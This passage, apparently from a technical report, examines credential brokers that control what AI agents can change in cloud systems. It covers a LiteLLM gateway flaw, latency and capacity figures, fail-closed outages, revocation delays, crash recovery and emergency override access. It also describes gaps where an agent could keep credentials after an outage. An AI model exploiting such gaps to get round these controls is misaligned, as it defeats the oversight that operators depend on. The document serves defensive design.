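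LiteLLM's second failure was closer to a break-in at a broker. The gateway's code for checking callers' keys inserted each key directly into the text of a database query. OSV's vulnerability record, *LiteLLM*, explains that an attacker without a valid key could send specially written text instead and read the gateway's database, including the credentials it managed. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected, a range that includes 1.83.0, the clean version LiteLLM released after the March attack.

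In their March update, Dholakia and Jaff had written that, based on the investigation so far, no unauthenticated attack on the gateway was possible. The next month, ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) relayed a report from the security company Sysdig that attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after its publication. An operator may therefore have less than two days to update a broker, even one whose developers have just had outside experts examine it. These reports do not establish how many gateways lost keys.

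### How much delay a broker adds

Jin and colleagues timed CapSeal on HTTP and SSH requests to test servers on the same computer, with 500 measurements for each protocol. CapSeal raised the median time for an HTTP call by 0.149 ms, from 0.160 ms without a broker to 0.309 ms. It raised the median for an SSH command by 0.208 ms, from 7.470 to 7.678 ms. The SSH times exclude logging in because the connection was already open.

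He and Yu's broker adds far more: a median of 28.2 ms to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 ms to an AWS firewall change. They ran 5,000 trials, one request at a time, using live cloud services. The table gives the time in milliseconds for each step:

| Step | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Check the certificate and match it to the request | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Reserve the single-use number in the database | 3.20 | 3.20 |
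| Ask the target for its current state | 12.10 | 85.30 |
| Create the short-lived credential | 12.10 | 46.70 |
| Write to the log | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| **Total** | **28.20** | **136.90** |

In He and Yu's broker, asking for the target's state and creating a credential account for 86% of the delay on Kubernetes and 96% on AWS. Both steps require calls to another service. CapSeal does neither, because it already has the key on the same computer and doesn't check whether the target has changed since approval. The difference in delay is therefore weak evidence of how efficient the two brokers' code is. Turning off the state check in He and Yu's broker cuts the AWS delay to 51.6 ms, but the broker could then open a port on a subnet that the company has shut down.

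He and Yu report 105.2 ms in their text for creating an AWS credential and 195 ms in their conclusion for the whole AWS delay, but neither figure matches their tables. The figures in the table above are more credible because the steps add up to the stated totals.

The measurements also leave out the time the separate gateway takes to approve a request, which could be minutes if a person must approve it. The caller's total wait, 40.7 ms on Kubernetes and 221.9 ms on AWS, is an estimate because He and Yu added the broker's delay to the usual time for a direct call instead of timing the two together.

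Deciding whether to allow a call takes very little of this time. Kodathala measured 0.006 to 0.030 ms for a decision by aiAuthZ. A different system, which consults a cloud registry, has a reported median of 53 ms. The aiAuthZ figure covers only the decision, so an agent on another machine would also have to wait for the network.

For most agents, even the AWS delay is small. The model calls in Kodathala's tests took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds, so an extra 136.9 ms would lengthen a step by about 1% to 12%. He and Yu consider their broker suitable for infrequent, high-risk changes but not for systems that must react within microseconds.

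Capacity may be a bigger constraint. With many simultaneous requests, He and Yu's broker reached 820 requests a second on Kubernetes, where the database was the main limit. On AWS it reached 240 before Amazon's credential service started rejecting requests. Running more copies of the broker would not raise Amazon's limit. Reusing credentials would reduce requests to the service, but a thief could then use a stolen credential for longer.

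### Refusing requests during an outage

A broker that cannot complete a check must either refuse the request, which is called failing closed, or let it through unchecked. In He and Yu's design, the broker fails closed for high-assurance actions if it cannot read the target's state or reach the revocation service. If the revocation service is unreachable, the broker starts refusing once its last cached answer is more than five seconds old.

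Under this policy, an attacker who can disconnect the revocation service cannot get a cancelled certificate accepted, but can stop every agent that depends on the broker. Such a stoppage may be acceptable for an agent that changes firewall rules once a day. It is more serious for one that adds servers when traffic rises, because refusing that change could make an outage worse.

He and Yu acknowledge that their broker is a single point of failure. They run three copies, which helps if one machine crashes but not if the copies lose the database they share. With separate databases, each copy would need a record of the single-use numbers the others had accepted. Kodathala warns that several copies of aiAuthZ without a shared record would accept repeated messages that the operator believes they are rejecting. Because the system would appear to work normally, the operator might notice this failure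 much later than an outage.

Strict checks can also block legitimate work when nothing has broken. He and Yu set their broker to reject a request if anything about the target had changed since approval, even a description or a label. In a simulation with many simultaneous changes, it rejected 4.2% of requests for this reason. Allowing harmless differences would reduce that number, but someone would have to decide in advance which ones are harmless.

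### Revocation and crashes

In He and Yu's system, the security team cancels outstanding approvals by raising the shared revocation number. The broker checks the current number every five seconds. In their tests, the broker was rejecting all the old certificates after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. The average is about half the polling interval, as expected if the number changes at a random moment.

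Credentials that the broker has already created keep working. An AWS credential with the minimum lifetime of 900 seconds, created just before the broker learned of the change, could work for about 905 seconds after the security team acted. A 60-second Kubernetes token could work for about 65 seconds. In an emergency, the security team may also need to block the session at AWS.

A crash between approval and action leaves it unclear whether the change happened. Retrying could make the change twice, while giving up could leave it undone. He and Yu's broker attaches an identifier to each request so that, after a restart, it can check with the target whether that request went through.

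Of 50 simulated crashes, 25 occurred before the broker had called the target. In those cases, no change took place and the agent had to apply for a new certificate. The other 25 occurred during or just after the call, and each time the broker determined what had happened and made no duplicate changes.

This method depends on the target storing the identifier. If the target offers no reliable way to look it up, the broker treats the certificate as used and requires a new approval. That prevents the broker from repeating the action on its own, but a new approval can still lead to a duplicate. For example, if a payment went through just before the crash, an agent that received only an error might request it again, and the new certificate would be valid. Whoever approves the second request needs to check the payment provider's records first.

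### Emergency access for people

During an outage, people may need break-glass access, which lets them make changes that the broker would refuse or cannot process. In He and Yu's design, an authorised operator signs an override request, and the broker checks the signature and the emergency policy before making the change. Each override triggers an alert and goes into the log.

The override helps if the revocation service fails, but not if the broker itself is down, because the broker has to process it. To cover that case, the company needs an identity that the target accepts directly. On AWS, for example, the company-wide rules that deny high-risk changes to everyone except the broker would also have to exempt that identity.

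Where a direct path exists, exclusivity holds only if no agent can reach the credential behind it. Theorem 1 assumes this separation and does not cover changes people make with emergency credentials. He and Yu do not assume that local administrators are trustworthy.

The company could keep the emergency key on a hardware device in a safe and use it only from a computer that runs no agents. The risk is probably greatest during the outage itself, when an engineer in a hurry might paste the key into an agent's conversation to get help with the repair, or sign in on a machine where an agent can use the same session. In either case, the agent would still have access after the outage unless somebody cancelled the key or ended the session.

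The company should therefore replace any emergency credential after use and compare the target's log with the list of intended changes. It should also rehearse the procedure, because if an emergency key doesn't work, engineers may rush to create a new one, perhaps with more permissions and no plan to remove it.
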